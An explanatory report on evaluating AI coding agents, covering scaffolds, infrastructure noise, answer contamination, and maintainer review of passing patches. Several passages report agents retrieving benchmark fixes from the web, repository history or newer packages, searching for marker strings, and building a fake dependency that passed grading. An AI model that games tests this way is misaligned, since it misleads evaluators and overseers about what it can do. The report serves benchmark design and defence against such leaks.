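The two stronger models' scores barely changed, perhaps because they were already close to 100%. The scaffold still affected token use, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

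Changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves even if its score stays the same. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research results, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of these differences would probably also appear between two runs with the same scaffold.

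More tasks can't fix this problem. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well rankings would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold scored at least 0.94, but rankings of the models themselves scored between 0.15 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the scores for models by at most 0.10, because the leaderboards had tried only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. A suite builder who wants to rank models should therefore test each one in several scaffolds. When the goal is to rank models on agent work in general, it also helps to vary the tasks. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

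### Time, tokens and machines

Agents also run into limits on time and output length. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, each agent had 50 minutes per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 of the 642 tasks, although the patch it had written by then still passed on 65 of them. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of terminal tasks, raised its time limit to eight hours, which the strongest models rarely reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

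Memory and processor limits also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) compared runs of the same Claude model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting shut down a task's container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, while the loosest set no limit. From the strictest to the loosest, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% and the score rose by 6 points.

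Raising the memory limit to as much as three times the recommended amount did not detectably change the score, since most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. With higher limits, agents began to solve tasks in ways that need more memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science libraries, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Other models write the calculations themselves and don't need the libraries. The limit can therefore change which model scores higher.

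The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic tested this rigorously only on its own models. It recommends guaranteeing each task a set amount of memory and setting a higher cut-off, chosen so that scores at the two levels don't differ detectably. It also recommends being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match.

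### What a reported score should state

Published scores often leave out these details. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares results on SWE-bench Verified and finds that model versions, reasoning settings and numbers of retries often differ between sources. The number of tasks can also differ. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks for two of its models because of infrastructure problems. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.

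Repairs to a benchmark also change its scores. When Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 tasks for version 2.1, some that no agent had solved became solvable. Its version numbers now show how a change affects old results. A change in the first number means evaluators must rerun the agents, a change in the second means they only need to regrade the saved answers, and a change in the third means the old scores still hold.

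To make a score comparable with others, a report should state:

- the exact model version and reasoning setting
- the scaffold and its version, tools and turn limit, or the prompt and code-extraction method for a single-answer test
- the benchmark version, the number of tasks run, any known broken tasks, and how the score counts crashes and missing results
- the temperature, the number of runs per task, the metric, and how the system chose a final answer if it made several attempts
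- the limits on time, prompt length and output length
- the guaranteed and maximum memory and processor power, and whether the agent had internet access
- the margin of error, whether it covers the choice of tasks or only repeated runs, and any correction for related tasks
- the result of every run on every task, so that others can make paired comparisons

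## Detecting and preventing answers that leak to the model

Developers may not know whether a model had already seen the test answers, so even a score report that lists every setting can leave this out. For example, the fix for Django's username bug is two changed lines in a public repository. A model can learn those lines in training, and an agent with internet access can look them up during the test. Either way, the score can rise without the model getting better at programming.

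### How answers reach the model

Base models learn mostly from public text and code, which include solutions to public benchmarks. A completion test prompts recall of these solutions directly, because the model continues a file much like one it trained on. Infilling tests built from published solutions make recall even easier, because the prompt contains the rest of the solution. An instruction-tuned model retains what its base model memorised, although it may be less likely to reproduce it when the request uses new words.

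Likelihood tests are especially vulnerable to leaked answers because they score the published answer itself. In the earlier example, a model gives `return a + b` a probability of 1/64 and spreads another 60/64 over other correct versions. If training on a copy of the answer swaps these two shares, the model still writes a correct function about 95% of the time, but its score improves from 0.5 bits per byte to about 0.008.

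Instruction data can leak answers to a tuned model that its base model never saw. A developer who trains on thousands of short Python exercises may include copies of HumanEval problems, or many problems in the same style. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, found signs of this when they compared scores on HumanEval+, which is HumanEval with EvalPlus's extra tests, to scores on easy programming-contest problems. Base models and commercial models did about equally well on both, while many tuned open models did much better on HumanEval+. DeepSeek's tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the contest problems. Leaked problems could explain the gap, but so could training data that covers too narrow a range of tasks.

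A developer can also overfit a benchmark without training on it, by using the score to choose between checkpoints, datasets or prompts. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best score will be about 2.8 points above the average by luck. Rerunning the best-scoring checkpoint removes the luck of a single run, but not any advantage it has because it happens to suit these particular tasks. This affects both base and tuned models. To measure the effect, the developer needs a second set of problems that was not used to make these choices.

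Answers that a model can find during the test are a separate problem. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, points out that this can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model. The problem mainly affects agents, including base models running in a scaffold, because a model that answers once without tools cannot look anything up.

### Searching the training data

When the training data is public, evaluators can search it for the answers. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched two large public collections, the Pile and the Stack. They compared each reference solution with every passage of the same length and measured how many characters would have to change for the two to match. They then ran the 500 closest passages through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming courses,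 which compares the structure of programs and ignores names and spacing. They counted a solution as seen if either method gave a perfect match.

The Stack contained 18.9% of HumanEval's solutions and 20.8% of those in MBPP's 500-problem test set, even after a filter meant to remove both benchmarks had been applied. The Pile contained 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions and 3.6% of MBPP's.

Text matching and structural matching catch different copies. The Stack contains a commented-out copy of one MBPP solution. Its text was 91% similar to the original, but its structural score was zero because comments aren't code. A function that checks a list for repeated items matched one that does the same for a graph, with a structural score of 93 but a text score of only 79 because the names differed. Structural matching also raises false alarms, such as a perfect match between an MBPP function that counts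 the positive numbers in a list and one that counts the numbers that are zero or less.

Both methods can miss a different correct solution, or the same solution in another programming language. The structural comparison also skipped any copy whose text wasn't already similar. Running it on all the Python files in the Stack would have taken an estimated 520,000 hours of processor time for MBPP alone.

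Rephrased copies are even harder to find. A training example might describe the username check as "validate a login handle" and loop over the characters instead of using a pattern. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shuo Yang and others as evidence that simply rewording benchmark samples gets them past text filters. A language model could judge whether two problems ask for the same thing, but it would probably also flag common exercises that two people wrote independently.

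Riddell and colleagues also measured how much the matches affected scores. StarCoderBase, a base model trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems whose solutions were in its training data. Removing those problems lowered its score from 41.6% to 33.8%. They might have been easier than the rest, so the researchers checked them on CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile, where only 2 of the 104 solutions appeared. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of the 104 problems, compared with 19.6% of the whole test set, so they were harder for a model trained on almost none of their solutions.

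This check works less well for HumanEval, because about half of the solutions in the Stack are also in the Pile. Having the answer in the training data also doesn't guarantee that a model will solve the problem. StarCoderBase failed one MBPP problem even though its training data contained at least ten programs similar to the solution. The task was to add n, n − 2, n − 4 and so on, but the model's code added all the numbers below n.

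Most developers keep their training data secret, so some detection methods look for answers to which the model gives a suspiciously high probability. Riddell and colleagues note that these methods work mainly when the training data contains several copies of the answer. The methods can also mistake a conventional solution for a memorised one, because a good model would give such code a high probability anyway.

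### Comparing problems by date

LiveCodeBench records when each problem first appeared, so it can be used to check for leaks without access to a model's training data. Its 2024 version has 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, mostly on LeetCode and AtCoder. If a model does much better on problems from before its training cutoff than on later ones, it may have trained on the earlier ones. When a developer doesn't publish the cutoff, LiveCodeBench uses the model's release date.

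The 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek base model, released around September 2023, solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May and almost none of those from September. The tuned version's score also dropped sharply after August. Because the base model showed the same pattern, the advantage on older problems probably came from pretraining data, and every model tuned from that base model would inherit it. GPT-4o's score fell on LeetCode problems published after its November 2023 cutoff. The models' AtCoder scores stayed fairly steady over the same period, apart from a possible change in May and June.

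A change in difficulty can also make a model score lower on problems published after its training cutoff. Suppose a model has seen none of the problems and solves 60% of easy ones and 20% of hard ones. If three quarters of the problems from before its cutoff are easy, it scores 50% on them. If only a quarter of the later ones are easy, it scores 30% on those. The different mix of problems explains the entire 20-point drop, which could be mistaken for a sign of contamination.

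Comparing easy, medium and hard problems separately helps, although the standards behind a website's difficulty labels can also change. A better check is to test another model on problems from the same months. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended in April 2023, before any of the problems appeared, and its score did not change drastically from month to month. If LeetCode had become much harder in September, GPT-4 Turbo's score should have fallen too.

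LiveCodeBench has only about 18 LeetCode problems per month, so a monthly score of 50% has a margin of error of about 23 points. DeepSeek's fall is far too large to be explained by this, but a 10-point change between two months would mean little. Combining months gives more precise figures. Codestral, another code model, scored 36.5% on problems from before February 2024 and 28.3% on later ones, but a difference of this size could still plausibly come from the choice of problems.

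A steady score also doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the answers. New contest problems can repeat old ideas, and a developer may add newer data during post-training without changing the published cutoff.

### Changing what the model might recognise

Another method is to alter a familiar task without changing the skill it requires. If the score falls, the model may have relied on remembering the original.

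In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, renamed the repository's files and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the definitions within files and rewrote some of the code near the bug. Software translated the agent's commands back to the original names, so the benchmark's own tests could still grade the result. The researchers also ran the tests on the reordered and rewritten code to confirm that the bug was still there and nothing else had broken.

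| Model | Original | All changes | New names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 40.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7 | 42.3 | not reported |

The losses of 6.0 to 14.4 points are the most recent estimate of how much familiarity adds to SWE-bench Verified scores. Gemini's loss is the largest partly because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the decline, while rewording the bug reports had almost no effect. For the two models whose actions the study breaks down, more than 80% of the additional actions were for exploring the repository. In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same patch.

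These losses could have causes other than memorised answers. Good names explain what code does, and a misleading name like `LedgerSuite` would slow down a programmer who had never seen Django. A model may also know Django the way an experienced user does, which is a real advantage on Django tasks.

The researchers tested whether the changes made tasks harder by applying them to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model scored 17.27% with and without the changes. This suggests that the changes don't add difficulty, but the evidence is weak. On SWE-bench Verified, the model lost about a quarter of its original score. The same proportional loss here would be only about 4 points, or 4 or 5 tasks, which a test of this size could easily miss. The 6-to-14-point range is therefore better read as the benefit of knowing the repository than as the benefit of having seen the answers.

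### Asking the model for the answer

Evaluators can also ask a model to reproduce a solution that it shouldn't have been trained on. OpenAI did this in the February 2026 study that led it to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task's number, description, gold patch and tests, and had up to 15 turns in which to try different approaches. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the tested model's answer contained. Where the evidence looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

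One of those examples is Django's username bug. Given only the task number, Gemini described the problem and wrote out both corrected patterns, with the right file and line numbers. The model could hardly have done this without having seen the fix.

The other two published examples are less clear. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of Astropy, an astronomy library, and the comment above them. The gold patch deletes these lines, so they appear in every older copy of the file, and the prompt already described the behaviour that the patch removes. The model may have remembered the old code and inferred the change.

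GPT-5.2 received part of a bug report about an unnecessary database query when a username is missing. It named the right file and method and reproduced the new condition word for word. OpenAI calls the result the exact gold patch (the reference fix), but the model put the condition two lines too early, before the code that looks for the username under another field name. That placement would make some valid logins fail. A model can therefore have memorized most of a fix and still get the task wrong.

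OpenAI found some recall in all three models but did not publish the share of tasks affected or the effect on scores. The same process found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

Chen, Yang and colleagues did a similar test with human judges, who revealed each bug report piece by piece and looked for details that the model hadn't yet received. For every model they tested, more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified showed evidence of leakage. However, this figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows the project could often guess. The model recalled part of the patch or tests in more than 18% of tasks.

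*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) used comparison tasks to account for such guesses. In one test, the model received only the project's name and the bug report and had to name a file that the fix changes. In another, it had to rewrite functions that the researchers had deleted from a file. They then measured how many five-token sequences in its answer also appeared in the fixed version.

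| Tasks | o3 names a correct file | Same, without file paths or imports in the report | Claude 4 Opus, overlap with fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% | 28.7% |
| Mostly newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% | 13.9% |

The paper's abstract gives 53% as the best file-naming score on other projects, slightly below the figures in its chart. The largest drop is between older and newer issues in the same projects, which is consistent with models memorising particular fixes. But people selected the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which also make the right file easier to guess.

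In a third test, Liang and colleagues gave models only the code before each change and asked them to continue it. Depending on the model, the output exactly matched at least one changed section in 11.7% to 31.6% of the tasks. They ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so there is no comparison to show how often a good model would write the same lines without having seen them.

A model that can recall a gold patch has seen the fix or a close description of it. But it may not have used that knowledge in the test, and it might have passed without it, so the share of recalled patches can't simply be subtracted from the score. Failure to recall a patch is also weak evidence that nothing leaked, because another prompt might have worked, and a model can know something useful without knowing the patch. For example, the tests for one Django task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the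 task description never clearly asks for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, which the model could have learned from Django's public release notes.

### Answers within an agent's reach

Agents sometimes find the answer during the test. CAISI found this to be rare in a late-2025 review of its own logs, but later studies found far more cases. In CAISI's logs for 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, OpenAI's o3 twice read a newer version of the code and used it in a successful solution, and none of the other four models did.

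Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built an agent to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix. It usually found the fix on the public web, and otherwise took it from later changes left in the repository's history. Cursor then removed the history, restricted internet access and repeated the tests.

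| Model | Benchmark | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1 | 73.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7 | 54.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3 | 76.1 |

The restrictions changed the ranking on SWE-bench Multilingual, where Cursor's own Composer 2.5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by about 3 points with open access but trailed it by more than 4 with restricted access.

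The score changes also show why counting retrieved answers exaggerates the problem. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix on about 55% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, but blocking access lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without the answer. Before repairing the benchmark, Dan and colleagues similarly found that one leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, but still solved 237 of them when they blocked GitHub. They also cite another repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, where blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

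How often agents do this varies with the model and the instructions. Cursor saw more attempts when it told the model to work without stopping. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro with the internet open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs. The test environment can also prompt a search. In one task about jq, a tool for processing data, the machine had a newer version in which the bug no longer occurred. The agent concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug and began looking for the fix.

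The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of leak in the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it uses. Laguna's developers removed the exposed history and found no significant cheating in their own runs. Deleting the history isn't always enough, because *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that agents also recovered answers from leftover copies of the code elsewhere on the machine.

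In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, replaced the SWE-Bench Pro tasks in its coding index with DeepSWE. It did so because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. The new tasks also differ in content and difficulty, so the change in scores doesn't measure the effect of leakage alone.

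### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Against training on answers | Against looking them up | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh problems | works until developers train on newer data | fails once a solution is public | a constant supply of new tasks |
| Private tasks | works while the tasks stay secret | works only if the solutions are private too | outsiders can't check the tasks |
| Restrictive licences | works only if developers respect them | none | fewer projects to choose from |
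| Marker strings | works only if developers filter for them | none | very little |
| Sealed environments | none | works if every source is closed | agents lose ordinary tools |

Testing only on recent problems also makes the test set smaller. To compare models fairly with DeepSeek's, Jain and colleagues could use only the 349 LiveCodeBench problems published since September 2023. The usable set shrinks further with each newer model, and scores from different periods aren't directly comparable if the difficulty of the problems changes.

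Using code with restrictive licences to prevent leaks relies on developers leaving that code out of their training data. The Stack, for example, includes only permissively licensed code. But another project may copy restricted code and label it with a looser licence, and an agent can read a public page whatever its licence.

A marker string is a unique piece of text that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can find and remove them from training data. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly for these strings and protecting published datasets with passwords. Filtering for markers misses problems copied without them, as well as the original fixes in project repositories, which never had them. An agent can also search for a task's marker string to find the answers, and Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists such searches among the behaviours its reviewers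 look for.

Sealed environments vary in how much access they block. The Center for AI Safety hides the project's history and blocks GitHub addresses, but warns in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that these fixes may be incomplete. Cursor blocks everything except approved package registries, which agents need for installing software. But a registry can also leak answers. CAISI saw o3 install a newer version of a library and read the fix there. Dan and colleagues allow connections only to the model and grade each patch in a fresh copy of the environment. The fresh copy was necessary because some agents that couldn't download a dependency had built a fake one, which passed on the original machine.

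Cutting off the internet makes the test less like normal work, where developers routinely read documentation. Artificial Analysis keeps access open for some tasks and reviews the transcripts instead. An agent may read a library's manual, but it scores zero if it retrieves the solution. This approach depends on software and a judge model detecting every case, and CAISI warns that its own review tool may have missed some.

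Private tasks offer the strongest protection against training on the answers, but only if the code behind them is private too. Artificial Analysis now uses 132 unreleased tasks from FrontierCode, a benchmark by the AI company Cognition. These tasks are changes to real open-source projects, so an agent could still find the original fix, and the review is still necessary. Evaluators who test a commercial model over the internet also send the tasks to its provider, and have to trust the provider not to train on them.

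Keeping a benchmark secret also prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks because their descriptions, tests and gold patches were open to inspection. Nobody outside Cursor can do the same for CursorBench, its internal benchmark built on non-public code, and Cursor has an interest in the results because it sells its own model. Benchmark owners can reduce this problem by giving independent auditors access. They can also publish tasks after retiring them, though outsiders could then check the old scores only after people had relied on them.

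## Whether maintainers would merge code that passes the tests

A project's maintainers might send back a patch even if it passes sound tests without the help of a leaked answer. Tests check what the program does, but maintainers also have to read, extend and repair the code for years.

### What review adds to tests

A maintainer might reject several patches for Django's username bug that would pass a good set of tests. One keeps the old patterns and adds a separate check for a final line break. The rule for valid names would then sit in two places, and someone could later change one and forget the other. Another corrects both patterns but also reformats the rest of the file, which hides the real change among dozens of others. A third comes with a new test that tries only ordinary names such as "ann". That test would have passed before the fix too, so it would not catch the bug if it returned.

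Automatic style checks catch only some of the problems that might lead maintainers to reject code that passes the tests. *SWE-CI* (2026) finds that models' successful solutions score better than human-written ones on pylint, which reflects things like line length and naming, but worse on a maintainability index, which accounts for how tangled the logic is.

METR first compared tests with review in a small study of 18 tasks from two large repositories, *Research Update* (2025). METR staff judged whether agents' pull requests were ready to merge without substantial extra work, checking for problems such as missing functionality, thin tests, poor documentation and formatting errors. *Research Update* reports that agents often wrote working code that couldn't easily be used as it was.

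### METR's study with maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which the projects' own maintainers reviewed the code. Its researchers were Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which builds documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. The four reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Five models wrote the changes, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

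The researchers uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project on GitHub. The maintainers reviewed it much as they would any other patch, either accepting it or requesting changes, and gave the main reason for each rejection. They could not run the project's automatic checks, but they knew the patches had passed tests. The researchers also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

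The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch, although some may have guessed. This precaution matters because reviewers in a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when the automatic checks had passed. This was true for all eight types of change.

To measure noise in the maintainers' decisions, the study also had them review 47 human-written gold patches without telling them which ones they were. All 47 had been merged years before, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The study therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. The automated score needs no adjustment because every gold patch passes the tests.

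Merge rates averaged 34.9 points below the automated scores before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. Together, these differences imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers would merge about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. By that calculation, about four in ten passing patches fall short of the human baseline, though METR describes this share as roughly half.

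The study's margins of error don't account for uncertainty in the 68% baseline. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 15 and 29 points, so the small sample probably doesn't explain the gap. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers would reject acceptable AI patches as often as they rejected human ones. If they recognised some of the old human patches, 68% is too high and the gap is smaller than it looks.

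The main analysis counts every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject, so any good patch that failed the tests makes the gap look larger than it is. The maintainers looked at 31 failed patches for 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task. But those patches were not a random sample, and OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 16% of the benchmark.

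### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

The maintainers had three main reasons to choose from when rejecting code: poor code quality (wordy code or departures from the project's standards), damage to other code, and failure to fix the issue. The last two are functional faults that the tests had missed.

The reasons for rejection show progress that may not appear in the merge rate. The merge rate barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

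Small objections account for some of the rejections. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches, yet rated them on average as 90% of the way to mergeable. Whitfill and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a looser standard, counting any patch that passed the tests and was rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The models' scores were still about half their automated scores.

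The researchers' main caveat is that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. The merged gold patches are the result of that process. The study doesn't show that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code, and the researchers think better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

### Whether merge rates are rising

The evidence is weak that models improved faster at passing tests than at writing acceptable code. The automated scores rose about 9.6 points a year faster than the merge rates, but the standard error is 5.5 points. When only models that were the best available at release are included, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the merge rate rose faster than the automated score.

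Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further and argues that merge rates hadn't risen since early 2025. The post compares three trends by leaving out one model at a time, fitting each trend to the rest and predicting the missing model's merge rate. A flat line had the smallest average squared error, 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step and 0.0129 for a rising line.

With only five models, a flat line could easily predict better than a sloped one even if there was real progress, because a slope fitted to four noisy points is unstable. When *Are LLMs not getting better?* appeared on LessWrong, one reader also pointed out that the series mixes mid-sized models with flagships and stops before Claude Opus 4.5, which many people considered a noticeable improvement. The data are too limited to show whether performance rose or levelled off.

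### How FrontierCode computes a score

Maintainers can't review every new model's patches by hand, so Cognition tried to write down their judgment in advance in a benchmark called FrontierCode, which first appeared in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 maintainers built the tasks from projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a short description and the project's guidelines on testing and style.

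Each task has a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. FrontierCode checks them in several ways:

| What it grades | How |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Hidden tests; on open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests or the code so that names and wording match |
| Regressions, build and formatting | Commands that must finish without an error |
| The agent's own tests | They must fail on the original, unfixed code |
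| Scope | Limits on which files and how many lines the patch changes, sometimes with a model's judgment |
| Code quality | A language model compares the patch with a written criterion |

Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would treat failing one as a reason to refuse the change. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Suppose a rubric has four blockers worth 2 points each and two lesser criteria worth 1 point each. A patch that fails only one lesser criterion scores 90%, while one that fails only one blocker scores zero.

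Cognition runs each model five times at every reasoning setting and reports the average score from the best setting. If the five runs above scored 90%, 90%, 100%, 0% and 0%, the average would be 56%, while the separate pass rate, which depends only on blockers, would be 60%. Reporting only the best setting slightly favours models with many reasoning settings.

Blocking criteria can be strict. In one published task, the agent has to add a function called `LOG_WARNING()` to a C++ project and use it for every warning. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line and printed the others directly to the error stream. This produces the same output as using the function for every line. But the patch fails a blocking criterion because, if someone later changed where the function sends its output, only the first line of the warning would go to the new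 destination.

The task description doesn't state this rule. Auditors of SWE-bench treat such unstated requirements as defects, whereas FrontierCode includes them deliberately, requiring an agent to infer what the maintainer wants. Including them is reasonable when the codebase or good practice makes the requirement clear, but harder to defend when two careful maintainers could disagree about it.

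To find bad criteria, the task's author tries to score well with a lazy or deliberately wrong solution, then writes a valid alternative to see whether the rubric rejects it. The author must also produce four solutions aimed at different scores between 0 and 100%. A Cognition researcher reviews every task, and researchers solve a random subset themselves.

### The claimed 81% cut in errors

Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode has an 81% lower "false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro. Later in the same announcement, they use the 81% for "misclassification errors", which include both false passes and false fails, and the comparison is with "other leading benchmarks". The figure comes from an analysis of agents' transcripts, but the announcement doesn't include the sample size or identify who decided which verdicts were wrong.

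A large improvement is plausible, since FrontierCode checks for the kind of overly strict tests that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro. But the 81% cut is relative, so it could mean a fall from 30% to about 6% or from 5% to about 1%. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the tasks are private. A low error rate on correctness also doesn't show how often the quality criteria match what other maintainers would decide.

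### Scores since June 2026

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on Main, the subset of the 100 hardest tasks, and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 53.3% on Main in version 1.1, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). Version 1.1 gives zero to runs that looked up solutions on the internet (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*), so its scores aren't strictly comparable with June's. But that rule can only lower a score, so it is unlikely to have caused the rise.

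Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October. It draws on 55% more repositories, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. It also has 43% more blocking criteria, many of which test thoroughness. For example, an agent told about a bug in one place may have to find the same bug in related code, much as a fix for Django's username check has to correct two patterns.

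| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own coding models, so it has an interest in these results. Its SWE-2 ranked third of the eight models on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0. Cognition may have tuned SWE-2, perhaps unintentionally, to the kind of task in the older version. Or the larger tasks in version 2.0 may expose a weakness that SWE-2 shares with Kimi K3, the model it was built from, which lost almost the same number of points. The drop is some evidence that Cognition did not design the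 new version to favor its own model. Epoch AI's chart of version 1.1 is not an independent check, because it uses the scores from Cognition's leaderboard. The models also ran in different scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

FrontierCode's standard is sometimes higher than the one maintainers applied in practice, so its scores don't measure the share of changes that maintainers would merge. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project accepted. Audits often found subtle flaws in the accepted code, and one found a security hole.

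### Agreement among reviewers

A maintainer can apply a rubric consistently and still record only a personal opinion. METR's study can't show how often two maintainers of the same project would agree, because the two from scikit-learn reviewed different patches. Other studies suggest that agreement depends on how narrow the question is.

For *OneCodeReviewBench* (2026), experienced engineers answered specific questions about code. In 100 cases with two reviewers, the answers agreed in 85 and differed in 7. The second reviewer abstained in the other 8, sometimes because the language or framework was unfamiliar. Open-ended judgments are less consistent. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five reviewers assessed reported mismatches between documents and code. All five reached a decision on 18 findings, but they were unanimous on only 6 of them. Two reviewers picked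 at random agreed 61% of the time, but the kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

It helps to break "Is this good code?" into questions like "Does the patch reuse the existing helper function?" But somebody still has to decide which failures should block a merge and how much weight to give the others, and those decisions are as open-ended as the original question.

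### Bias in model judges

Model judges also do best on explicit rules. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a model agreed with the majority of human annotators on 85% of decisions about whether code broke a stated requirement (kappa 0.71).

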